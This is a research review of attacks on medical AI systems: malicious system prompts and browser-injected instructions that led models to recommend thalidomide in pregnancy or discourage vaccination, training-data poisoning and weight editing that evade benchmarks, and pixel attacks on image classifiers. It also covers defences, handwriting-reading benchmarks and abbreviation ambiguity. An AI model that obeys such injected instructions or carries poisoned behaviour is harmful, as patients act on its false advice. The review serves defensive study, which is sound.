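Many AI medical assistants are general commercial models inside another company's application. The application adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, to whatever the doctor or patient types. Users usually can't see this prompt, so whoever controls the application can change the assistant's advice without users knowing. The model is likely to follow harmful instructions placed there, because developers train models to follow the system prompt.

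In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from intensive-care patients at a US hospital. They first used GPT-4 to shorten the notes to about a sixth of their length. They kept 200 notes for testing and used the other 1,000 to fine-tune (further train) models.

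For each patient, the model had to decide whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, what medication to prescribe and which diagnostic tests to order. The attacks were meant to make it discourage vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen as part of a dangerous drug combination, and order unnecessary scans. The table shows how often GPT-4 and GPT-4o made each recommendation without an attack, with a malicious system prompt, and after fine-tuning on corrupted examples.

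| Recommendation | GPT-4: normal | GPT-4: malicious prompt | GPT-4: poisoned data | GPT-4o: normal | GPT-4o: malicious prompt | GPT-4o: poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% | 4% | 2% | 88% | 6% | 20% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 81% | 77% | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| Ultrasound | 21% | 80% | 77% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| CT scan | 49% | 90% | 89% | 64% | 90% | 92% |
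| X-ray | 32% | 63% | 62% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| MRI scan | 25% | 89% | 85% | 30% | 94% | 97% |

The malicious prompts were short and written by hand, so this attack takes little skill. Newer models were no safer. Llama 3.3 was more vulnerable than the Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4. PMC-Llama, an older medical model, resisted the malicious prompt best, recommending the dangerous combination for only 11% of patients. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor understanding of instructions. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, it recommended the combination for 74% of patients.

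The wording of a malicious prompt has to suit the patients. When Yang and colleagues used the same prompts on published case reports, GPT-4's vaccine advice changed less. They had written the attack for people still in hospital or just out of treatment, and many of the case reports described a completed recovery. They name drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might profit from such an attack. But the attacker has to run the application or break into it, and far fewer people can do that than can send a letter.

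Malicious code can also alter a message on its way to a legitimate application. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated this with three small commercial models. They scripted conversations between a patient and an assistant for 12 clinical situations and ran each one three times per model with an attack and three times without, for 216 conversations in total. The attack altered the patient's second message, which asked for treatment. In some conversations it promoted a treatment with weak evidence, such as red ginseng for diabetes. In others it supplied fabricated studies or guidelines to support a dangerous treatment, such as thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

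The assistant's next reply contained the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94%), compared with 4 of 108 normal ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in every attacked conversation. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. When the patient then asked about safety, the assistant's answer still contained the unsafe recommendation in 69% of the attacked conversations.

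The team then tried the thalidomide case on three larger models, with code in the patient's browser adding hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five out of five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four out of five. Without the attack, none of them recommended it. Five runs of one conversation can't establish a precise rate, since a model that recommends the drug 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs about 5% of the time. But they are enough to show that these models had no dependable safeguard, even against recommending a drug well known to be dangerous in pregnancy.

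An attacker could deliver such code through a browser extension. This would be especially dangerous for patients who use a chatbot at home, because no clinician reads the answer before they act on it. But the attack only reaches people whose browser or plug-in the attacker controls, and it fails if the application builds its prompts on its own server from data that the browser can't change. Kearns's redesign did this, which blocked an attack that had worked in 59% of attempts on the original application.

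### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, the attacker acts before anyone uses the model, either by corrupting the examples a developer trains it on or by training a harmful version and offering it to others. The model can then give bad advice even when the hospital's prompts are clean, because of what it learned in training.

The "poisoned data" columns in the table above show how well this worked. Not all of the change is due to the corrupted answers, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on clean examples also raised its rate of X-ray recommendations from 60% to 72%. But poisoning raised it to 98%, and clean training had almost no effect on recommendations of the dangerous drug combination.

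Yang and colleagues then checked whether ordinary benchmarks would reveal the damage. They tested clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three standard sets of medical questions, MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The versions poisoned to order unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than their clean counterparts on all three. The other poisoned versions scored lower, usually by less than four percentage points. The largest drop was on PubMedQA, where the version poisoned to prescribe the drug combination scored 61.2%, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart.

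A drop of 6.5 points is more than the absent or minor effect that Yang and colleagues describe, given a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. It still wouldn't help a hospital much in detecting the attack, because a hospital that receives a poisoned model has no clean version to compare it with. It would see only a score of 61.2%, close to the 61.6% that one of the clean models scored. The benchmarks miss the attack because they don't test the recommendations it changed. A hospital would be more likely to notice if it ran the model on its own patients' notes and compared the model's prescriptions and test orders with those its doctors chose.

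How much data an attacker has to corrupt is less clear. In a test that also included GPT-3.5, Yang and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays it kept growing until that share reached around 75%. An outsider would struggle to corrupt that much of a hospital's training data, but someone who trains a model and gives it away controls all of the data used to train it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, from January 2026, collects laboratory studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples gave success rates of 60% to 95%, depending on the type of model. Many of those studies used general data instead of clinical data. Yang and colleagues suggest that complex medical tasks need more poisoned examples, since their models had to produce a convincing justification along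 with the wrong answer.

An attacker who has the model file can plant false medical facts without any training data from the hospital, by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reported that changing 1.1% of the weights was enough. The altered model repeated the false facts in its answers and performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

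### The pixels of a medical image

Before language models, research on attacks in medicine mostly concerned image classifiers. Finlayson and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker pushes the model towards a wrong answer. The attacker nudges all the pixels in that direction, recalculates and repeats. People usually can't see the result because, as in the earlier calculation, each change can be small when all of them push towards the boundary between right and wrong answers.

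Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, used this method to cut a large chest X-ray classifier's accuracy from 97% to 1%. A much simpler network, equally accurate on normal images, fell only to 88%. The researchers mention fraudulent billing of insurers as a possible motive for such attacks.

The attack is far weaker without a copy of the model. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, attacked a classifier that looks for malaria in images of blood cells and is small enough to run on a portable device. Its accuracy fell from 97.9% to zero when the changes to the images were calculated using the classifier itself, but only to 81% when they were calculated using a substitute model. Vision-language models give attackers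 an easier option because they can read text, so an attacker can write an instruction on the image.

### Attacks in real care

None of these experiments is evidence that anyone has attacked a clinical AI system in routine care, and their success rates don't indicate how often it happens. A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Kearns points out that an altered report looks like a normal one. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell malicious responses from clean ones, and it got fewer than 1% right. A hospital that has never recorded an attack therefore can't be sure it hasn't had one. To investigate a suspicious dose, staff would need the original letter as the software received it, the full system prompt and the exact version of the model. They will have these only if someone decided beforehand to keep them.

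### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence to add is an instruction telling the model to put its standing instructions, or ethical behaviour, ahead of anything it reads. Its effects vary too much to rely on. In MPIB, such an instruction cut the rate of serious harm from tampered documents from 8% to 2% for Qwen-2.5 72B, but raised the rate from direct attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 76% to 87%. When Clusmann and colleagues told their models to behave ethically, the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 65% to 28%, but the other three models showed no significant improvement. A hospital that adds such an instruction therefore has to test the effect on its own model.

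Another approach is to have a second model clean up the question and the documents before the main model sees them. Lee, Jang and Choi used a small model for this, and also counted how often the main model wrongly refused harmless medical questions.

| Model | Serious harm from tampered documents, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 8% → 5% | 3% → 4% |
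| MedGemma 27B | 27% → 9% | 2% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% → 23% | 9% → 10% |
| Meditron 70B | 53% → 38% | 16% → 34% |

Meditron improved modestly but refused a third of harmless questions, which would make it useless in a busy clinic. Lee, Jang and Choi say that these cleaners are only a research baseline, and stronger ones may do better. Screening for suspicious phrases also gave limited protection. Kearns's filter never rejected a legitimate request, but it stopped only two of the 20 attacks he placed in record fields. Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of the model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content, but this alone didn't protect any of the four models. The second copy receives the same image, so the hidden instruction can affect it too.

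Rewording the input can disrupt an attack that depends on particular phrasing. It cut the success of attacks on GPT-4o by an average of 33% for malicious prompts and 43% for poisoned data, but had much less effect for Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who adapts to this defense by including reworded prompts in the poisoned training data. The benefit shrank to about 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama 3.3. Rewording also adds a step to every request and can garble a dose in a medication list.

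Limiting what the model can access is more dependable, because it works even when the model follows the attacker's instructions. After Kearns's redesign, the success rate of attacks aimed at something other than the report's diagnosis fell from 22% to 3%, and the share of correct reports rose from 73% to 87%. The main drawback is the engineering work, since someone has to rebuild the application and decide which data and tools each agent needs.

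The main protection against poisoned models is knowing where the model and its training data came from. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning left some of the weights unusually large, but this is hard to recognise without a clean version for comparison. Shrinking those weights reduced the success of the X-ray attack on Llama 3.3 from 100% to 72% and helped less with attacks that were more effective to begin with. A hospital that accepts models only from trusted suppliers gives up some cheap or specialised ones and still has to rely on the suppliers' controls.

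Developers can defend against pixel attacks by training the classifier on attacked images. Rodriguez and colleagues had reduced the large chest X-ray classifier's accuracy to 1%, but after this training it stayed at 61% under attack, even when the attacker could change each pixel by up to ten times as much. On untouched images, the training lowered its accuracy from 97% to 90%, and that of one of their eye-scan classifiers from 95% to 63%. A hospital that has never seen a pixel attack would therefore get many more everyday errors in return for protection it may never use.

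A permission list can't stop an assistant from writing a false diagnosis or dose, so Kearns recommends checking clinical outputs without relying on the LLM. Software that compares each dose with the drug's normal range would flag atenolol 500 mg, whether a hidden line or a stray pen mark had caused it. It would miss a change from 50 mg to 100 mg, because both are normal doses. A person has to compare the draft with the visible letter to catch that change, which takes up some of the time the hospital wanted the assistant to save.

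## Reading handwritten notes and prescriptions

The assistant in the atenolol example can wrongly draft "500 mg" from a genuine handwritten letter, and the error can arise at several steps. Software that reads a prescription has to find the writing in the image, turn the marks into characters, identify the drug, dose and duration, and match the drug's name to a real medicine. Older systems use a separate program for each step. A vision-language model can do them all in one pass, which makes it harder to trace an error to a particular step.

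### Errors at each step

Software can lose handwriting when it crops the photograph, before it tries to recognize any text. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, Jayaraman (2026) studied a prescription-reading system that runs entirely on a phone and cuts each line out of the photograph with an upright rectangle. Because handwriting often slopes, the rectangle could be several times taller than the writing and mostly empty, and the recognition software then read one prescription line as blank.

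The misread digits and letters come from character recognition. A wrong digit in a dose is usually hard to spot, but some errors are obvious, as when the phone reader turned aceclofenac, a painkiller, into "ACEC2OFENAC".

A system can also read the characters correctly but put them in the wrong field. The phone reader sometimes listed a clinic or a doctor as a drug. In one test it doubled the frequency of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, because it took "twice a day" from the line for another medicine. Forms have the same problem when people don't fill them in as intended. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) describes South African maternity records in which staff squeeze extra test results in beside the printed spaces and write dates vertically across several boxes.

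The last step is to work out which medicine the name refers to. Similar brand names make this difficult. *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice* (Modi, Khumalo and colleagues, 2022) found that pharmacy staff confused Allerway with Allergex. Generic names can be just as similar. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) examines pairs for which ISMP and the US Food and Drug Administration recommend capitalising the letters that differ, as in predniSONE and prednisoLONE. This helps on printed labels but not in a doctor's handwriting. A model can also transcribe a brand name correctly but give the wrong active ingredient because it lacks the pharmacological knowledge.

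### Where the phone reader lost medicines

Jayaraman's test used 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, six typed and nine that Jayaraman copied out by hand. The handwritten photographs contained 45 medicine entries, counting each medicine once per photograph, and the original reader found none of them. Jayaraman traced each missing medicine to the step that lost it. A quality check rejected the photographs containing 30 of the entries, another 13 never appeared in the recognised text, and only two reached the language model in readable form.

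The reader failed on typed prescriptions for a different reason. It found six of 31 entries. The model caused 22 of the 25 misses by choosing text from the header or the advice section, or a word such as "Cap." (capsule), instead of the drug name.

Before showing any medicine to the user, the reader applied fixed rules. One required the drug's name to appear in the recognised text, on a line that also had a dose or a form such as "tablet". Without these rules or the quality check, the reader produced 45 unsafe outputs (names that matched no drug on the prescription). With both, it produced one and found just as many correct medicines. Jayaraman credits the rules for this, although the quality check had also removed about a quarter of the photographs. Such rules take little effort to add and are worth having, but they would do little against an attacker, who could write a false drug and dose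 on the page in the expected format.

Jayaraman later replaced most of the reader. The new version cut out sloping lines correctly and used a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model instead of a 270-million-parameter text model. The table shows the effect on the 45 handwritten entries of adding the changes one at a time.

| Version | Drug names readable in the text | Medicines found | Found with the quality check off |
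|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected cropping | 34 | 1 | 2 |
| New model picks out the medicines | 34 | 12 | 24 |
| New model also re-reads the lines | 42 | 20 | 41 |

Corrected cropping made most of the names readable, but the small model still picked the wrong text. Replacing only the model wouldn't have worked either, because the original crops contained so little readable text. Evaluators who looked only at the final list could have concluded that neither fix was worth making.

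The quality check then became the main obstacle, since it rejected photographs containing 21 of the 25 entries the new reader missed. Jayaraman kept the check to stop garbled text from being read as the wrong medicine, although turning it off produced no unsafe outputs in this test. The new reader also took about a minute per photograph, up from about 12 seconds.

These results are weak evidence of how the reader would perform in a clinic. All the handwriting came from one person, the prescriptions were synthetic, and Jayaraman chose the improvements after seeing how the reader failed on the same photographs.

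### Why an illegible word becomes a plausible one

A vision-language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the text generated so far, and which words usually occur together in the training data. The image normally determines the answer when the handwriting is clear, but the other two factors have more influence when it isn't.

Suppose a scrawl fits the name of drug A twice as well as that of drug B, but B is ten times as common in similar prescriptions. Together, these give odds of five to one in favour of B. B may well be the best guess, and an experienced pharmacist might make the same one. But the model outputs "B", spelled correctly, with nothing to show that the handwriting looks more like A.

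Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested this tendency on printed pages with known correct transcriptions. They altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary web text, for example by scrambling the letters inside a word, and had 15 systems transcribe the result. A faithful transcription would keep "prbolem" rather than correct it to "problem". Two conventional character-recognition programs made some mistakes but never restored the original word. Among the vision-language models, the share of errors on scrambled words that restored the original ranged from zero for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 59% for olmOCR-2, a model specialised in reading documents. The tendency is therefore common but not inevitable. Restorations were also infrequent on these clear pages, since olmOCR-2 made errors of any kind on fewer than 5% of the scrambled words.

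To see how the rewriting happens, the team had a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, read one highlighted word per page. The model restored the original word in 5% of cases when they scrambled the letters and in 6% when they swapped in similar-looking ones, but never when they used random letters. It gave the altered word extra weight when processing the image, so the rewriting didn't come from ignoring it. The model was more likely to restore a word when the alteration moved the model's internal values only slightly away from those for the correct word. Of the 20 scrambled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter with the smallest shift. It restored 8% to 10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. If the same holds for handwriting, short brand names will be at greater risk than long generic ones.

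Scrambling some of the words on a page can also make a model misread the others. When Lee and colleagues did this, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the untouched words rose from 0.4% to 2.9%.

When a model guesses a plausible word, the guess may be wrong. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), a document-reading model corrected "ayreadl" to "already" but changed a scrambled version of "repeated" to "expected". *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) reports that models also rely too heavily on language patterns when blur, low contrast or an obstruction hides part of a document. Benchmarks made up mostly of clean modern documents may not reveal this problem. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan records, warns that better scores on such benchmarks may partly reflect better guessing.

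Misreading a dose can lead a model to output the wrong drug, as a Dutch hospital study found. For *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*, Jacobs, Beca and colleagues (2026) asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians to write out a list of ten medicines as they normally would. GPT-4.1 did well overall, with a median score of 38.5 out of 40, but it sometimes read the dose of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, as 30 mg instead of 500 mg. Ciprofloxacin doesn't come in a 30 mg strength, and the model replaced it with gliclazide, a diabetes drug. Jacobs and colleagues attribute the swap to generative models' tendency to favor a coherent answer over a literal one.

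Gliclazide can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who doesn't need it. A dose-range check wouldn't catch the error, because 30 mg is a normal dose of gliclazide. The check would have caught "ciprofloxacin 30 mg", so the model's correction made the original misreading harder to detect.

Instructions for taking the medicines led to more errors than their names. GPT-4.1 misread the dose or frequency in 3% of simple entries, but in 27% of those with specific times and 35% of those marked "as needed". These instructions vary more from patient to patient, so knowing the drug doesn't help much to guess them.

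### RxScribe Bench

The most detailed test of current models on real prescriptions is RxScribe Bench, from September 2026. Somil and colleagues ran four models three times on each of 200 Indian outpatient prescriptions. Two annotators recorded the correct value of every field and labelled each field's legibility as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. The benchmark treats "partial" and "blurred" fields as hard, and "not visible" fields as absent.

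The benchmark reports four kinds of result separately:

- Correctness measures how much of the prescription the model got right.
- Hallucination counts values that the model made up.
- Engagement measures whether the model fills in fields that contain writing and leaves the others blank.
- Robustness compares performance on hard and clear fields, so here the word means reliability on messy inputs.

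The correctness score gives each field a credit between 0 and 1. Precision, $P$, is the total credit divided by the number of fields the model filled in, and recall, $R$, is the same credit divided by the number of fields that had a value. The score combines them as

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

so a model can't score well by filling in only the easy fields, or by filling in everything. Somil and colleagues calculate $F$ for each run and average the results, giving every prescription equal weight. The last column of the table counts invented medicines and wrong active ingredients together, per run.

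| Model | Correctness | Medicines only | Everything else | Fabricated medication entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 77.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 55.1% | 78.9% | 0.88 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.5% | 49.5% | 78.9% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.7% | 47.1% | 75.6% | 0.92 |

All four models scored 20 to 29 points lower on medicines than on the rest of the page. Part of this gap comes from the grading. An entry in the medicine table is either right or wrong, while a small spelling mistake in a diagnosis or an address still earns partial credit. Strict grading makes sense for medicines, but it makes it impossible to tell from these scores how much harder the medicines were to read.

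The models produced about one fabricated medication entry per prescription, mostly by giving the wrong active ingredient for a drug that was on the page rather than by inventing a drug. These errors are still dangerous if software uses the ingredient to check for allergies or interactions, but better handwriting wouldn't prevent them.

### Skipped fields and the two scores

A model can leave a hard field blank, and Somil and colleagues report two scores that treat blanks differently:

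$$\text{delivered} = \frac{\text{credit earned on hard fields}}{\text{hard fields present}}$$

$$\text{attempted-only} = \frac{\text{credit earned on hard fields}}{\text{hard fields answered}}$$

The delivered score counts a blank as wrong. The attempted-only score leaves blanks out, which creates a selection effect. Suppose two models can each read the same 50 of 100 hard fields. One answers all 100 and scores 50% on both measures. The other skips 30 of the fields it can't read, so its delivered score is still 50%, but its attempted-only score is 50 out of 70, or 71%.

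| Model | Clear fields, delivered | Hard fields, delivered | Hard fields, attempted-only | Hard fields attempted | Absent fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 69.5% | 49.2% | 63.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5% | 51.0% | 63.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.0% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2% | 46.4% | 57.9% | 80.1% | 79.4% |

Muse Spark 1.2 has the highest attempted-only score, by a tiny margin, but it also skipped the most hard fields and comes third on the delivered score. To make such skipping visible, the benchmark reports how similar each model's attempt rates are on hard and clear fields:

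$$\text{parity} = 1 - \left|\text{attempt rate on hard fields} - \text{attempt rate on clear fields}\right|$$

Parity ranges from 89% for GPT-5.6 to 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The drop in score from clear to hard fields can also be misleading, because a model that reads both badly will show only a small drop. Muse Spark 1.2 has the smallest drop, at 16 points, partly because it has the lowest score on clear fields.

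Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 attempted the most hard-to-read fields, but they also filled in 17% and 21% of the blank fields, respectively, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 and 9% for Muse Spark 1.2. A hospital that tells its model to always give an answer may therefore recover more faint doses but also get more invented ones.

Giving blanks no credit is a fair way to test reading, but a blank and a wrong dose have different consequences because a pharmacist can see a blank and phone the clinic. Subtracting the delivered score from the attempt rate gives the points lost to wrong or partly wrong answers, and the remaining lost points come from blanks. On hard fields, GPT-5.6 lost 22 points to blanks and 29 to wrong or partly wrong answers, while Claude Opus 5 lost 20 and 34. If a blank counts as one-twentieth as bad as a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of an assistant that asks about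 a dose, Muse Spark 1.2 moves from third place to first and Gemini 3.1 Pro from first to third. The best model for a hospital therefore depends on whether someone will follow up on the blanks.

The benchmark has no separate label for writing that is present but illegible, so it doesn't show whether these models would abstain when a word can't be recovered, which is when a plausible guess is most dangerous.

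### How an average hides the hard fields

Hard fields make up only 1,740 of the 21,405 fields with a value, or 8%. Weighting GPT-5.6's delivered scores by the number of fields gives

$$\frac{1{,}740 \times 49.23\% + 19{,}665 \times 69.50\%}{21{,}405} = 67.9\%$$

If GPT-5.6 couldn't read any of the hard fields, the first term would be zero and its score would drop only four points, to 63.9%. That would still be slightly higher than the scores of Claude Opus 5 (63.6%) and Muse Spark 1.2 (62.7%). A buyer who compared only these averages could choose a model that fails on every hard field over one that reads about half of them.

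The average score also depends on whose handwriting the test used. In a clinic where 40% of fields were hard to read, GPT-5.6 would score about 61% with the same accuracy on hard fields and on the rest as before.

### Hospital records and referral forms

Hospital records contain more free text than prescriptions do, and models read it less well than they read tick-boxes and dates. Pather and colleagues compared 17 models on maternity records, using four invented forms for initial screening and 49 real ones with personal details removed. The best recent models reached about 85% accuracy. On free text, even the best of them, Gemini 3.1, had a word error rate of 0.50, meaning it substituted, left out or added about one word for every two in the correct text. Some of these errors may be harmless differences in spelling or shorthand, but a nurse couldn't rely on such a transcript without the original.

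Pather and colleagues also report that when a model couldn't interpret a field, it left the field blank, gave the closest plausible value or made something up, without flagging any uncertainty. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of invented content, at 6%.

A reviewer can catch such errors more easily if the software shows where each value came from. *RAPTOR+* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could do this on synthetic cancer referral forms, some with handwriting and crossed-out entries. The model had to extract each value and draw a box around the evidence for it. The table shows how often the value was right, and how often it was right with at least half of the box on the correct evidence.

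| Model | Correct value | Correct value and usable box |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on similar forms | 96.1% | 75.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 supplied a box for 82% of fields, but a doctor who trusted the boxes would often look in the wrong place. Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the test had only 47 forms, and real referrals may vary more. A correct box shows the doctor which ambiguous loop of handwriting to check, though it doesn't settle what the loop means.

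### How well people read the same kind of writing

In the Dutch study, ten people rated the legibility of each list, and the GPT models generally scored worse on the lists the raters found harder to read.

Modi and colleagues showed 59 South African pharmacists, assistants and trainees five real prescriptions, chosen because they were illegible. They confirmed the correct readings with the doctors who wrote them. Participants read only 20% of drug names and 18% of dosages correctly. Seven per cent read Prexum, a blood-pressure drug, as diazepam or lorazepam, which are both sedatives, and 11% read its dose as 4 g instead of 4 mg.

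The models in RxScribe Bench earned about half of the available credit on hard fields, but these figures don't show that they read better than pharmacists. Modi and colleagues picked unusually bad prescriptions, and two-thirds of their participants were still in training. The hard fields in RxScribe Bench, by contrast, are ones that its annotators managed to read.

Participants who couldn't read a drug name usually said they were unsure. Of all drug-name responses, 62% were "unsure" and about 18% were wrong. Outside the survey, unsure staff can also ask someone. Almost all participants said they had asked a colleague about an illegible prescription, and 80% said they contact the prescriber when in doubt. An assistant that fills in a likely drug name removes the cue to check with someone.

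A fair comparison would give pharmacists and models the same images and count "unsure" separately from wrong answers. RxScribe Bench's two annotators provide only a rough human baseline. They agreed exactly on 96% of entries, but only 8% of the fields with a value are hard, so the other 4% of entries could include half of the hard fields or more. A third person may have had to settle the reading of some writing labeled readable in the benchmark.

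## Abbreviations, shorthand and missing units

Abbreviations can make a typed note ambiguous even when it is legible. "MS" might stand for multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate (a strong painkiller), or magnesium sulfate, which is used to prevent seizures in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

Shorthand like this is too common for a model to treat as an exception. Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and Abdul Kareem (2023) found that 19% of the words in a collection of Malaysian electronic notes were abbreviations, according to *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The share will differ between hospitals and languages, and many abbreviations are as harmless as "BP" for blood pressure.

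### Unknown, ambiguous and incomplete

Sometimes the model doesn't know an abbreviation, perhaps because only one country or specialty uses it. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, take 63 psychiatric notes translated from German into English and rewrite them for patients. The model turned "n3", a code for a package size, into "three times a day". A glossary of local shorthand would prevent this error.

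When an abbreviation has several meanings, a glossary doesn't help, and the model has to infer the right one from the rest of the note. "Pt" can mean patient, physical therapy or prothrombin time, a measure of how fast blood clots. One of the dictionaries used in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* lists 5,794 meanings for 3,758 abbreviations.

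A number without a unit can leave the quantity unknown even when every word in the note is clear. If a note gives a child's weight as "22", a paracetamol dose of 15 mg per kilogram is 330 mg if the writer meant kilograms and 150 mg if they meant pounds. The child's age would usually settle it, since 22 kg is typical of a six-year-old and 22 lb of a one-year-old. If the note doesn't give the age either, someone has to weigh the child or ask.

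### The safety lists

Patient-safety organisations have long tried to stop clinicians from using the most dangerous shorthand. ISMP publishes a long list of error-prone abbreviations, and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has a short "Do Not Use" list for medication orders.

| Shorthand | What readers mistake it for | What to write |
|---|---|---|
| U or u | 0, 4 or "cc" | unit |
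| IU | IV or 10 | international unit |
| QD, QOD | Each other | daily, every other day |
| 1.0 mg (trailing zero) | 10 mg | 1 mg |
| .5 mg (no leading zero) | 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| MS, MSO4, MgSO4 | Each other | morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate |

Most entries on these lists guard against marks that people misread on paper, and software can misread them on a scan too. A model that receives typed text gets the decimal point in "1.0 mg" intact, so the trailing zero matters much less. But "MS" is ambiguous even when typed, so a hospital whose assistant reads only typed notes still needs the lists. The lists don't help with notes already in the record, or with letters from practices that ignore them.

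### "MS" as a probability problem

Suppose a note from a labour ward says "MS 4 IV given", without a unit. Both drugs fit, because 4 mg is an ordinary intravenous dose of morphine and 4 g is an ordinary first dose of magnesium sulfate in pre-eclampsia. To choose between them, a reader needs to know how often each meaning occurs on that ward and how well each one fits the rest of the note. Bayes' rule combines the two:

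$$P(m\mid e)=\frac{P(m)\,P(e\mid m)}{\sum_{m'}P(m')\,P(e\mid m')}$$

- $m$ is one possible meaning of "MS", and the sum runs over all of them.
- $P(m)$ is the prior, the share of uses of "MS" in that department that have this meaning.
- $e$ is the evidence in the surrounding note.
- $P(e\mid m)$ is how likely the writer would be to use those surrounding words if they meant $m$.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They are based on the assumptions that "4 IV given" rules out multiple sclerosis and fits morphine and magnesium equally well, and that "for severe pain" is 20 times as likely to follow morphine as magnesium.

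| Department | Prior for sclerosis, morphine, magnesium | Chance of morphine after "MS 4 IV given" | Chance of morphine after "MS 4 IV given for severe pain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 96%, 3%, 1% | 75% | 98.4% |
| Emergency | 30%, 60%, 10% | 86% | 99.2% |
| Labour ward | 5%, 20%, 75% | 21% | 84% |

With the losses used earlier for a question and a wrong dose, the assistant should ask whenever its best guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the note doesn't mention pain, that chance is at least 14% in every department, so the assistant should always ask. If the note does mention pain, the assistant can write "morphine" in neurology and the emergency department but should still ask on the labour ward, where the chance of error is 16%. If a hospital considers confusing these two drugs ten times as bad as an ordinary wrong dose, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and the assistant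 should ask in all three departments even when the note mentions pain.

A unit would have made it clear sooner which drug "MS" meant. If "4 mg" is 1,000 times as likely to appear in a note about morphine as in one about magnesium, then "MS 4 mg IV given" on the labour ward has a 99.6% probability of meaning morphine, even without any mention of pain.

An LLM doesn't normally do this calculation explicitly, and its estimate of how common each meaning is comes from its training text instead of the hospital's notes. Telling it which department wrote the note can therefore help. The coding tool in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* uses the department to expand "PCI" in cardiology notes to percutaneous coronary intervention, a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. It can also search the web if the department doesn't settle the meaning. But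 a model that gave the department too much weight would misread "MS" in the notes of a pregnant woman who has multiple sclerosis.

The 5% threshold also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and telling a model to decline when unsure may not help much. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) gave models that instruction and had them answer questions for clinical registries from unprocessed patient records. The models were still far less accurate than human staff, and their accuracy fell as the questions became more ambiguous. Those questions weren't about abbreviations, but a hospital should still check how often its model is right about the meanings it rates as 95% likely.

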